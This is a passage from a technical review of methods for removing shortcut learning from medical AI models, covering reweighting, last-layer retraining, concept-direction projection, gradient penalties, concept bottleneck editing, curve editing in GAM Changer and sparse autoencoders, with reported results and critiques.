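Errors in the drain labels make this worse. If a labelling program wrongly finds a drain in 5% of the 950 images with neither disease nor drain, about 48 mislabelled images join the 50 that do show a drain, and almost half of the most heavily weighted group has no drain. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye and found drains in three that an automatic labeller had marked as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but a developer should have people check the labels in the smallest group.

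Equal group weights also change how common the disease appears to be. In the NIH training data, about 3% of images show pneumothorax, and equal weights would raise this to 50%. The network would then predict risks that are far too high until someone recalibrated it. Another choice of weight avoids this:

w = P(disease status) × P(drain status) / P(both together)

These weights break the link between drain and disease but leave the overall frequency of each unchanged.

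### Separating the disease from the proxy

Müller and Berens tested how well such rebalancing works, alone and combined with methods that change the network. They built three training sets in which a proxy matched the label in 95% of images. In the first, the label was whether a handwritten digit was high or low, and the proxy was the thickness of the pen strokes. In the second, made from CheXpert images, the label was pleural effusion and the proxy was the patient's sex. In the third, made from retinal scans, the label was drusen, small deposits that can be a sign of eye disease, and the proxy was an artificial filter imitating a scanner artefact.

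For rebalancing, the researchers repeated images from the rare groups, which has much the same effect as giving them more weight. Their other methods try to keep information about the proxy away from the prediction. In most of these, the network's last activation has two parts, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting the proxy. Training then minimises

L = L_classification + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

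where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets how much that counts. One choice for D is distance correlation. It compares every pair of images in a batch and is high if images that are close together in z₁ also tend to be close together in z₂. Another choice is an estimate of mutual information, which requires an extra network. Adversarial training instead uses a single activation and penalises the network whenever a second classifier can predict the proxy from it.

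The hardest test reversed the link between proxy and label, so that relying on the proxy produced wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training method | Digits | Pleural effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
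| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing combined with distance correlation gave the most consistent results. For pleural effusion, however, the combination scored 0.85 and rebalancing alone scored 0.84, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The gain was clearer for drusen, where the proxy was artificial. A developer with reliable proxy labels should therefore start with rebalancing and add a separation method only if it improves the results for the groups that matter.

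The two approaches did differ inside the network. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from z₁, the disease part, 85% of the time. Rebalancing lowered this to 67%, and the combination lowered it to 54%, close to guessing. The combined model may therefore be safer under untested conditions, but the experiments on age showed that a network can encode an attribute without using it.

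The benefit depends on how strong the shortcut was. In the digit experiment, no method helped much unless the proxy matched the label in more than 85% of cases. Real proxies are often weaker than the 95% match used here.

All these methods work during training, and the researchers trained every network from the start with a proxy label for each image. A hospital that has bought a finished model can't use these methods without the training data and the means to retrain the model.

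### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining needs much less data and computation. It keeps most of a trained network and replaces only the step that turns the final activation into a prediction. In the drain example, it works as follows.

1. Freeze every layer except the last, so that their weights can't change.
2. Collect labelled images that the network did not see in training, and sort them into the four groups.
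3. Take equal numbers from each group. If the smallest has 50 images, this gives 200.
4. Run these images through the frozen layers and save the activation v for each one.
5. Fit a new last layer, p = σ(w·v + b), where w and b are the new weights and σ turns any number into a probability.
6. Recalibrate the model for the real frequency of the disease and test it separately in each group.

The method depends on the frozen layers already encoding the disease. Suppose the activation has two numbers, one that rises with a drain and one that rises with the edge of a collapsed lung. The old last layer might give the drain a weight of 2 and the lung edge a weight of 0.2. In the balanced images the drain does not predict a collapsed lung, so retraining might change the weights to 0 for the drain and 1.5 for the lung edge. But if neither number responded to the lung edge, retraining would remove the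 drain's influence without adding any signal of the disease, and the AUROC would fall towards 0.5.

A developer can test the assumption by fitting a last layer on images without drains and measuring its AUROC on other patients without drains. If the AUROC is low, the earlier layers need retraining too.

Pedersen and colleagues provide a partial test of this kind. They froze the image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and trained 17 small linear classifiers, called probes, one after each of the network's 16 building blocks and one at the end. On NIH images, the last probe detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in patients without them, so the frozen layers seem to hold a good deal of information about pneumothorax that doesn't depend on the drain. But the probe was overconfident in both groups, so a new last layer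 would still need recalibration.

Boland and colleagues found that artificial noise spread over a whole image affected a network's early layers, while a small coloured square affected the later ones. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real proxies by measuring each probe's confidence, the distance of its prediction from 0.5. In the NIH images, confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose, which they consider consistent with a local shortcut such as a drain. In pneumothorax images from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner, confidence jumped at block 3, which could reflect scanner noise.

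These curves are weak evidence about shortcuts. In the NIH images, confidence rose at block 13 for pneumothorax patients both with and without drains, which would also happen if the disease itself became recognisable at that depth. The Spanish test set had only four pneumothorax cases from one scanner, whose images also carried a letter "R" in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether the shortcut was spread out or local.

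If a scanner's noise alters the early layers' activations, every later activation may contain it, and a new last layer may not be able to separate it from the disease. Boland and colleagues therefore correct the intermediate layers as well. They train a teacher network on a small, balanced set of images, then train a student network on the full, biased set. At each chosen layer, the student's loss includes a penalty for predictions that differ from the teacher's. They report that the student often did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. The developer doesn't need proxy labels for the full dataset, but someone has to put together the balanced set by hand.

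### Retraining without group labels

Sorting images into groups requires the developer to know the proxy and label it. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to avoid this requirement by looking for features that a model's wrong and correct predictions share. If a network diagnoses pneumothorax both in patients who have it and in healthy patients with drains, the activations of the two groups may share the feature that caused the errors.

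The method starts with images that the network didn't see in training and classified with high confidence. For each class, it gathers the images that the network correctly placed in the class and those that it placed there by mistake. It then searches for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A, and projects each activation v onto them:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

The search favours directions for which s alone is enough to produce the network's prediction, while keeping s close to v. The result s is the suspected shortcut. The last step retrains only the last layer, by minimising

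λ × (loss on the full activations) / (loss on the shortcuts alone)

This ratio falls when the layer predicts the correct label from v and when it predicts poorly from s, so the layer learns to stop using s.

Zheng and colleagues report that this made models more robust on a range of datasets. In medicine, the main risk is that false alarms and true cases may share a real sign of disease. For example, a bulla, a large air pocket in a damaged lung, can look very much like a pneumothorax. If the network confuses the two, the method could treat the dark, air-filled region as a shortcut and train the network to ignore it. The method also can't find a shortcut that causes no false alarms in the held-out images, such as a drain when every patient who has one also has pneumothorax. Developers can use the method to avoid labelling the training data, but they still have to label a test set and check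 what the network has unlearned.

### Filtering images by concept

Another way to reduce the labelling is to have a program describe each image in words, and then remove images that contain the proxy. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used unlabelled nature photographs to train a model that can describe images to write short phrases distinguishing one image from another. They then applied it to 29,967 images of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a public archive. Some of the benign lesions have coloured calibration patches beside them, so a classifier can learn that a patch means benign.

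The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without being given any information about the patches. Xiang and colleagues grouped similar phrases, kept the ten groups that best identified the part of the archive known to contain patches, and removed the 6,463 training images that matched those groups most strongly. Of the removed images, 95.5% contained a patch, and the filter removed 83.4% of all the images with patches. They then retrained only the last step of the classifier, a logistic regression on how closely each image matches each phrase.

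The correction was tested by inserting a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had identified correctly. Before filtering, the patch made the classifier misclassify 74.9% of them. After filtering and retraining, it still misclassified 59.9%, a dangerous failure rate for patients with melanoma.

The filter's imperfect recall may explain part of this. The figures imply that about 1,200 images with patches stayed in the training data, and if their lesions were all benign, a patch there still perfectly predicted a benign lesion. The frozen part of the system may also contribute, since a patch can change how well an image matches hundreds of phrases unrelated to patches. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test the effect of removing 6,463 images at random. Each error rate covers only the images that the given classifier had first classified correctly,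 so the two rates come from slightly different sets of images.

Filtering and reweighting share a further limit. If the training data contain no malignant lesion with a patch, no weight can balance the groups, because the formula would divide by zero. Removing benign images with patches makes patches rarer, but still leaves the classifier with no example of a patch beside a malignant lesion. Müller and Berens list another approach, creating the missing images. A developer could paste patches onto malignant training images, giving the classifier direct evidence that a patch doesn't mean the lesion is benign. The test should then use real patches, or at least patches of a different colour and shape, because a network can also learn to recognise the pasting.

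## Editing learned curves and concepts in a trained model

Retraining on better data changes a model only indirectly, because the developer chooses the data but the training process sets the weights. If part of a trained model has a meaning people can name, such as the curve for body temperature or the direction for a chest drain, the developer can change that part directly. Such an edit usually needs less data than full retraining, and clinicians can help make it. The main difficulty is that a model seldom stores a concept in only one place.

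### Editing a curve by hand

Generalized additive models are the easiest to edit, because they calculate a separate score for each input and add the scores up. The readable model of pneumonia deaths that Caruana and colleagues built is mostly of this kind. For a yes-or-no outcome,

log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve fitted to one input. If a developer lowers the curve for temperature by 0.2 at some point, the log odds fall by exactly 0.2 for patients with that temperature and stay the same for everyone else.

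*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets clinicians edit these curves on screen. The user selects a stretch of a curve and can drag it, level it, replace it with a straight line or make it rise throughout. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's performance for all patients, for those in the selected stretch and for subgroups such as women. It also logs each edit, and users can add their reasons to the log and undo any edit.

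To make a stretch of the curve rise throughout, the program finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to intervals with more patients. Suppose three neighbouring intervals have scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 1.3 and contain 30, 10 and 20 patients. The second score is lower than the first, so both intervals receive their weighted average, (30 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.7) / 40 = 0.925. This removes the dip but also slightly lowers the score of the 30 patients in the first interval.

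A physician on the research team used the program on a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital. The inputs were seven measurements, including temperature and heart rate, and 83 keywords from the recorded reason for the visit, such as "fever" or "fall". The model had an AUROC of 0.865. The physician made three changes to its temperature curve.

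| Temperature | Original curve | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Around 96°F (35.6°C) | A peak in risk | A straight line from 95°F to 96.5°F |
| 103 to 104°F (39.4 to 40.0°C) | A small dip | Levelled |
| 104 to 105.5°F (40.0 to 40.8°C) | Many small dips | Forced to rise |

The dip between 103°F and 104°F may reflect clinicians' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that doctors first gave these children fever medicine and waited to see how they responded, so any treatment for sepsis came too late to count in the data. The model would then predict a lower risk for a feverish child because doctors tend to wait. The physician feared that a child could die because their temperature fell in one of the dips and the model raised no alarm.

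These edits are medically reasonable, but a test on held-out patients can't confirm them. The outcome label records treatment, so if doctors do wait at 103.5°F, the levelled curve will predict the label less well there. A small fall in AUROC would not show that the edit was wrong. The records also don't show how high the corrected curve should be, just as they could not show how many asthmatic patients would die of pneumonia without early care. The clinician must estimate that height from other knowledge.

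### How correlated inputs can undo an edit

Editing a curve removes only that curve's contribution. Suppose a sepsis model adds 1.0 to the log odds for a lactate order and 1.0 for a blood culture order, and doctors nearly always place the two orders together. Together, the orders multiply a patient's odds by e² = 7.4. If a clinician sets the lactate curve to zero, the pair of orders still multiplies the odds by e = 2.7, so half of the effect on the log odds remains.

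Refitting the other curves after the edit makes this worse. If doctors always placed the two orders together, their effects could not be separated in the training data, and the culture curve would rise to 2.0. Every prediction would then be the same as before the edit, even though the displayed lactate curve would still be flat. The developer should therefore edit related curves together and keep them fixed during any later refitting. Some generalized additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and temperature, which the developer should also check.

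GAM Changer can help find the related curves. When the user selects part of a curve, the program compares the affected patients with all patients on every other input and lists the inputs with the largest differences first. Wang and colleagues designed this list mainly to reveal unequal effects. For example, an edit to the risk of very old patients affects more women than men, because women live longer. The same list would probably show that children with a temperature of 103.5°F often have "fever" among their keywords. If the doctors' waiting also lowered the score for that keyword, levelling the temperature curve would correct only part of the problem.

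A simple check is to compare the average prediction for patients with and without the unwanted signal, before and after the edit. If the difference between the two groups hardly changes, other inputs still carry the signal.

### Removing a concept direction

A neural network has no separate curve for a chest drain, but it may have a concept direction along which the activations of images with and without drains differ. The simplest edit makes all patients equal along that direction. Let h be a patient's activation, v the concept direction scaled to length one, and m the average activation of clean cases, which here means images without a drain. The dot product v·h measures how far the activation lies along v. The edit subtracts a multiple c of v, chosen so that the result matches the average clean case:

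v·(h − cv) = v·m

Since v has length one, v·v = 1 and c = v·(h − m). The edited activation is therefore

h′ = h − v(v·(h − m))

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues use this formula in *Reactive Model Correction*, and the method is known as projection. The remaining layers compute the prediction from h′ instead of h. No weights change, so a hospital with access to the activations can apply the edit to a finished model without retraining. Concept steering in language models also changes activations along a direction.

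For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, 4) and m = (1, 0). Then

- h − m = (2, 4)
- v·(h − m) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4
- h′ = (3, 4) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)

If the remaining layers use the first coordinate to detect the disease, the disease signal has fallen from 3 to 0.36. Part of that fall may be correct, because a drain moves the activation along v, which also raises the first coordinate. Suppose the drain moved this patient's activation by 2 along v. Without the drain, the activation would have been (1.8, 2.4), so the disease signal should be 1.8. But the formula treats all 4.4 as the effect of the drain, including the part that came from the disease.

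The edit also affects patients who have no drain, changing an activation of (3, 0) to (2.28, −0.96). If two patients differ only in the first coordinate, the edit shrinks that difference to 1 − 0.6² = 64% of its original size. Projection damages whatever overlaps with the concept. If the drain direction were (0, 1), with no overlap, the edit would leave the first coordinate at 3.

Bareeva and colleagues looked for such overlap in a network that classifies skin lesions from photographs, some of which contain a bright reflection from the light source. Photographs without a reflection varied considerably along the reflection direction, although projection assumes that they hardly vary along it. Images with pale skin or white patches lay far along this direction, and those features may matter for the diagnosis.

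Even without any overlap, projection corrects only some of the errors that a drain causes. It makes every patient look like one without a drain, which can prevent false alarms in patients who have a drain for another reason. But if the network has learned that patients without drains are usually healthy, it will probably still miss the untreated pneumothoraces it missed before. To catch these cases, the developer has to lower the alarm threshold or retrain the later layers.

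### Penalising sensitivity to the proxy

One response to the overlap is to leave the activations as they are and retrain the later layers to ignore the concept. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune the network with the loss

L = L_classification + λ × (∇f(h)·v)²

where f is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The term in brackets is the sensitivity of the prediction to the concept, and λ sets how strongly training penalises it. The developer has to freeze the chosen layer and all earlier ones, since otherwise v might no longer match the concept.

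Fine-tuning can do less damage than projection. In the projection example, a network that uses only the first coordinate has the gradient (1, 0), so its sensitivity along v is 0.6. Fine-tuning could change the gradient to (1, −0.75), which gives a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A drain then no longer changes the output, but a difference in the first coordinate keeps its full effect, whereas projection leaves only 64% of it. The network uses the second coordinate to cancel the effect of the drain, which adds any noise in that coordinate to the prediction. Fine-tuning could not remove the drain's effect and keep the disease's if both moved activations in exactly the same direction.

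The researchers tested the method on two medical datasets with artificial proxies. In X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate bone age, they brightened the images of one class. In photographs of skin lesions, they hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values of one class, a barely visible change. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images that all contained the proxy.

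| Accuracy in %, clean / with proxy | Uncorrected | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hand X-rays, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Hand X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Skin lesions, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
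| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

The gradient penalty gave the best accuracy on images with the proxy in all six tests. Projection came close for VGG-16 on the hand X-rays but was eight points behind on the skin lesions, and on both datasets it left EfficientNet less accurate than no correction did. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 percentage points. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that such losses occur because the proxy overlaps with useful features.

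They also tested an older method that penalises attributions in pixels marked as irrelevant. It left the accuracy of VGG-16 on brightened X-rays at 49.8%, which is unsurprising because brightness affects every pixel, so there is no region to mark. A concept direction can represent such a proxy and requires only that each image be labelled as having the proxy or not, but the direction has to be accurate. Directions computed from the average difference between images with and without the proxy had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the true change in activations, compared with less than 0.6 for directions taken from a classifier's weights.

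The penalty can also apply to one output at a time, whereas projection changes the activations for all of them. For example, a network that detects both pneumothorax and badly placed tubes should use information about a drain only for the second task.

### Correcting only some cases

Bareeva and colleagues also use projection, but only on images that meet a condition. The condition can be that the network predicted a class associated with the proxy, that a separate classifier detected the proxy, or both. A clinician could also decide case by case whether to apply the projection. The network first makes an ordinary prediction, and if the condition holds, the later layers run again on the edited activation.

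They tested this on skin lesions with three real proxies: plasters, ink marks and reflections. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on images to which they had added a reflection.

| Accuracy in %, clean / with reflection | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Projection for every image | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
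| Only for certain predicted classes | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Only if a proxy is detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Only if both hold | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Projecting every image lowered EfficientNet's accuracy on clean images to 51.5%. Its F1 score, which is low when a model performs poorly on rare diagnoses, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. The model was probably giving nearly every lesion the most common diagnosis.

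Conditional correction avoided most of this damage, but partly by correcting less. When both conditions had to hold, ResNet's accuracy on images with a reflection rose only from 50.1% to 50.3%. VGG-16's rose from 20.1% to 27.4%, far below the 56.8% it reached when projection was applied to every image. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that a condition can fail to trigger when the correction is needed. Using the predicted class as the only condition was the most reliable choice, improving all three networks' accuracy on images with reflections.

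The condition protects patients without the proxy, but those who have it still get the full projection, along with any damage it does to the disease signal. Among test images that naturally contained one of the proxies, EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 83.9% without correction to 58.9% with both conditions. The uncorrected accuracy may be inflated, because the proxy often points to the right diagnosis in these images. The set seems to be very small, since every accuracy reported for it is a multiple of 1/56.

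If the edit for chest drains were conditioned on the predicted class, it would apply only when the network predicts pneumothorax. The edit could then remove false alarms, but it would never apply to an untreated pneumothorax that the network had missed.

### Editing concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then calculates the outcome from them, usually with one weight per concept. A clinician who sees "chest drain" among the concepts can make this kind of edit by setting its weight to zero. Correlated inputs are a problem here too. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out that the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and that a model that relied heavily on the removed concept may perform badly without it.

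They therefore retrain the model after removing a concept, using the model's own scores for that concept instead of hand-made labels. Their method, CBDebug, has three steps after a person chooses the concepts to remove.

1. Record how strongly each unwanted concept is present in every training image, according to the model.
2. Give each image a weight that breaks the link between those scores and the outcome. To calculate the weights, train a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of scores and outcomes from pairs in which the outcomes have been shuffled. If the classifier gives a pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image's weight is η / (1 − η).
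3. Alter images in which the unwanted concept and the outcome follow the usual pattern, for example by blending in another image, and retrain the whole model on the weighted data.

In the earlier example of 2,000 X-rays, 900 showed both pneumothorax and a drain. After shuffling, about 475 would show both. An ideal classifier would give such a pair η = 475 / (475 + 900) = 0.345, and the weight would be 475 / 900 = 0.53. The 50 images with a drain but no pneumothorax would each get a weight of 475 / 50 = 9.5. The earlier formula that keeps both frequencies unchanged gives the same weights, but the classifier also works with several concepts at once and with continuous scores.

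Enouen and Galhotra report that worst-group accuracy improved by up to 26% over the original model on image datasets with known spurious correlations. For medical use, the main concern is the quality of the concept scores. If the score for "chest drain" also rises when a lung has collapsed, the method will treat part of the disease as a proxy, and retraining will make the model ignore it. A developer should first check the scores against a few hundred hand-labelled images. The method can't remove a proxy that isn't among the model's concepts.

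In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) use edits to concepts as training examples. They map the activations of a trained imaging model into BioMedCLIP, a model trained on about 15 million pairs of medical images and text, which provides scores for named concepts. When the resulting bottleneck model misclassifies an image with a known diagnosis, a program changes the most influential concept scores to 0 or 1 until the prediction is correct. The researchers then fine-tune the last layer on the altered scores and the correct diagnosis.

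They tested this on ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic, with 34 concepts, and on 1,000 chest X-rays, with ten.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, familiar data: accuracy | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Ultrasound, unfamiliar data: accuracy | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| Ultrasound, unfamiliar data: AUROC | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Chest X-rays: average AUROC | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The gain on unfamiliar ultrasound images is about eight images out of 644. On the familiar data, the original model without a bottleneck was more accurate, at 0.890. On chest X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for consolidation but fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for fluid in the lung tissue.

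The procedure may explain why the gains are small. The program stops as soon as the last layer gives the correct answer, so fine-tuning uses examples that this layer already classifies correctly. The program doesn't check whether an altered score matches the image. It could correct a missed cancer by marking fluid in the abdomen that isn't there, which would train the model to make the right diagnosis for the wrong reason. Thapa and colleagues had clinicians review predictions and interventions on the ultrasound data, which should catch some of these errors. But the scores in the table measure overall performance, so they don't show whether the model relies less on proxies such as scanner types or text printed on the image.

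### Five corrections on the same networks

Methods are hard to compare when each study uses its own networks and proxies. In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same biased networks. The corrections included last-layer retraining, projection followed by fine-tuning, the gradient penalty, and Group DRO, which retrains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

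The fifth was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which creates images that the training data lack. A generative model changes each image slightly until the network's prediction flips, and a teacher decides whether the true class has also changed. For example, the generator might add a drain to an X-ray of healthy lungs, and the network might then predict pneumothorax. A radiologist would label the lungs as still healthy, and the image would be added to the training data as an example of a drain without pneumothorax. The method can therefore work even if the original data contain no such case.

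The researchers tested counterfactual distillation on nine versions of five datasets. Most versions had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images each. The method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions, but five of those six contained simple coloured squares or photographs of celebrities. Its results on the medical datasets were more mixed.

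Two of the three medical datasets were versions of Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases. The proxy was image colour, which differed between two hospitals. In the strongly biased version, colour matched the class in 98% of all images. In the partly biased version, 98% of the cancer images had one colour, while the healthy images were evenly split. The third dataset contained ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth but is not a valid way to determine it.

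| Accuracy in %, average of groups / worst group | Camelyon17, strongly biased | Camelyon17, partly biased | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3 / 9.2 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.2 / 23.0 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| Projection | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 81.3 / 68.7 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
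| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7 / 45.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

A different method had the best average in each column. Delzer and Bender chose the average as their main measure, but the worst group better represents patients whose proxy and disease do not match. Counterfactual distillation was not the best method for the worst group in any of the medical versions. On the partly biased Camelyon17 images it did worse than no correction, and the researchers could not find out why.

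The follicle results are too close to rank the methods. The smallest group has about 12 test images, so one image changes the average by about two points, which is more than the 1.2-point gap between the two best methods.

The methods also differ in how many labelled examples of the proxy they need.

| Method | Labels used for the correction |
|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 32 images, eight from each group (372 for follicles) |
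| Group DRO | All 800 training images (1,205 for follicles) |
| Projection and gradient penalty | Images of one class with and without the proxy, with as few as eight of the rarer kind |
| Counterfactual distillation | No proxy labels, but a judgement on about 4,000 generated images |

The 4,000 judgements would be a lot of work for a pathologist. The study instead used a second network, trained on balanced data that a hospital with a biased dataset would not have. This probably favoured counterfactual distillation, which Bender had also helped to develop. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it works best on images that the network has not seen, and the researchers reused training images to give every method the same data. The network usually already classified all 32 of them correctly, so there was little left to learn from them.

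Spectral Relevance Analysis produced no usable proxy labels for some datasets, and on the others the corrections usually worked less well with its labels than with true ones. On the follicle images, average accuracy after the gradient penalty was 79.8% with true labels but 68.8% with automatic ones, which is below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

Every method except counterfactual distillation also used proxy labels in the validation set to choose its settings. When a group has only two validation images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average across groups by 12.5, so a poor setting can score best by luck. Projection and the gradient penalty are most affected because they have many settings to try, including the layer to edit. On the follicle images, the chosen version of projection reached 76.6% on the test set, while a version that differed only in how the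 researchers computed the direction would have reached 81.1%. A developer who can pay for only a few more labels should therefore probably label rare cases for the validation set before trying another method.

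## Finding and suppressing features with sparse autoencoders

A developer can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first naming the proxy or labeling examples of it, both of which are needed to compute a concept direction. An SAE is a small network that learns to express each activation of a larger network as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. If a feature responds to line breaks or section headings, the developer can subtract it from the activations.

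### Training an SAE

The developer freezes the model under study, runs many patient records through it and saves the activations h of one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary and keeps only the k largest:

z = TopK(Wh + b)

The second half, the decoder, adds up the features that remain:

ĥ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j in the layer's activations, and training also adjusts W, b and c. The loss is the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², which does not include the patient's outcome, so the features only have to reproduce the activations.

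Suppose a layer has two numbers, c is zero, and the dictionary has a lung disease feature with direction (1, 0) and a note template feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). For an activation of (4.3, 1.9), the encoder might give the disease feature a strength of 3 and the template feature a strength of 2. The decoder then returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6). This falls short of the activation by (0.1, 0.3), a squared error of 0.10.

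A small k makes the features easier to name, because when hundreds can be active at once, training does little to give each one a distinct meaning. Instead of fixing k, an older type of SAE adds the penalty λΣ|zⱼ| to the loss, so the number of active features depends on λ and can stay high. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, which encourages the smallest to hold the broadest concepts.

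*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) trained SAEs on FlatASCEND, a model that reads a health record as a sequence of events, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin. Each SAE represents an activation of 384 numbers using at most 16 of its 3,072 features. At layer 6, in the middle of the model, the SAEs reproduced 85% to 90% of the variance in the activations, so looking only at the features misses the other 10% to 15%.

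### Naming the features

Researchers usually name a feature in a text model by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. The name then describes what those passages share, but the feature may activate more weakly on something else.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) adapted SAEs to 48-hour intensive care records. They tied each feature to a few variables, such as blood pressure and lactate, and to certain periods of the stay. A language model named each feature based on the patients in whom it was most active. Four clinicians rated 30 of the names for plausibility and gave average scores of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5.

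A feature's name can be plausible but wrong. Yeo and colleagues also had a language model explain predictions using the named features. Both clinicians and an automated judge tended to prefer these explanations to ones based on ordinary attributions, but the advantage largely disappeared without the names. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any input.

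Comparing features with measurements is a stricter check. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) compared SAEs on six models of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For each of 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate, they chose the feature that correlated best with it in the training data and then tested that feature on other patients. The average correlation was between 0.27 and 0.35, depending on the model. At 0.35, a feature accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a measurement. Heart rate and the duration of the main spike were among the measurements that single features tracked best. For many others, naming the best-matching feature after the measurement would overstate how closely the two are related.

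### Features that mix physiology and care

In FlatASCEND, features in deeper layers responded to more types of event. At the input, 45.7% of features responded to only one type, compared with 0.5% at layer 6, where the average feature responded to 30. The single feature that best predicted death responded mainly to high troponin, but also to a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement.

A developer who wants to remove the influence of clinicians' actions would find some of these features easy to judge. One responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the drugs that keep ventilated patients sedated, so it mostly reflects treatment. Another is harder to judge because it combines a high white cell count with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors). Suppressing it would remove a sign of infection along with the doctors' response to it. Yeo and colleagues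 found a similar mixture in features for vasopressor-dependent shock.

SAEs may combine signals of physiology and care because they occur together. Doctors usually give antibiotics to patients who show signs of infection, so one feature can reproduce both with little error. Nothing in training separates physiology from care. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that single features in another model trained on health records appear to match known clinical syndromes. These features are useful for understanding a model, but a syndrome also brings together symptoms, tests and treatment.

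Rewriting activations as features can also lose information. Sainsbury and colleagues used simple classifiers to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They applied these classifiers separately to the original activations, the SAE features, and counts of each type of event.

| AUROC | Original activations | SAE features | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 American hospitals | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
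| MIMIC-IV | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.864 |

In MIMIC-IV, the features did worse than event counts. On whole stays, the features reached 0.997 and beat the original activations, but the end of a stay contains events, such as comfort care orders, that reveal the outcome. A developer who tested an SAE only on complete records would therefore think it had lost no predictive information.

### Whether the same features return

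SAE training starts from random numbers, so a second run can produce a different dictionary. To measure the difference, researchers pair each feature with its closest counterpart from another run and calculate the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical.

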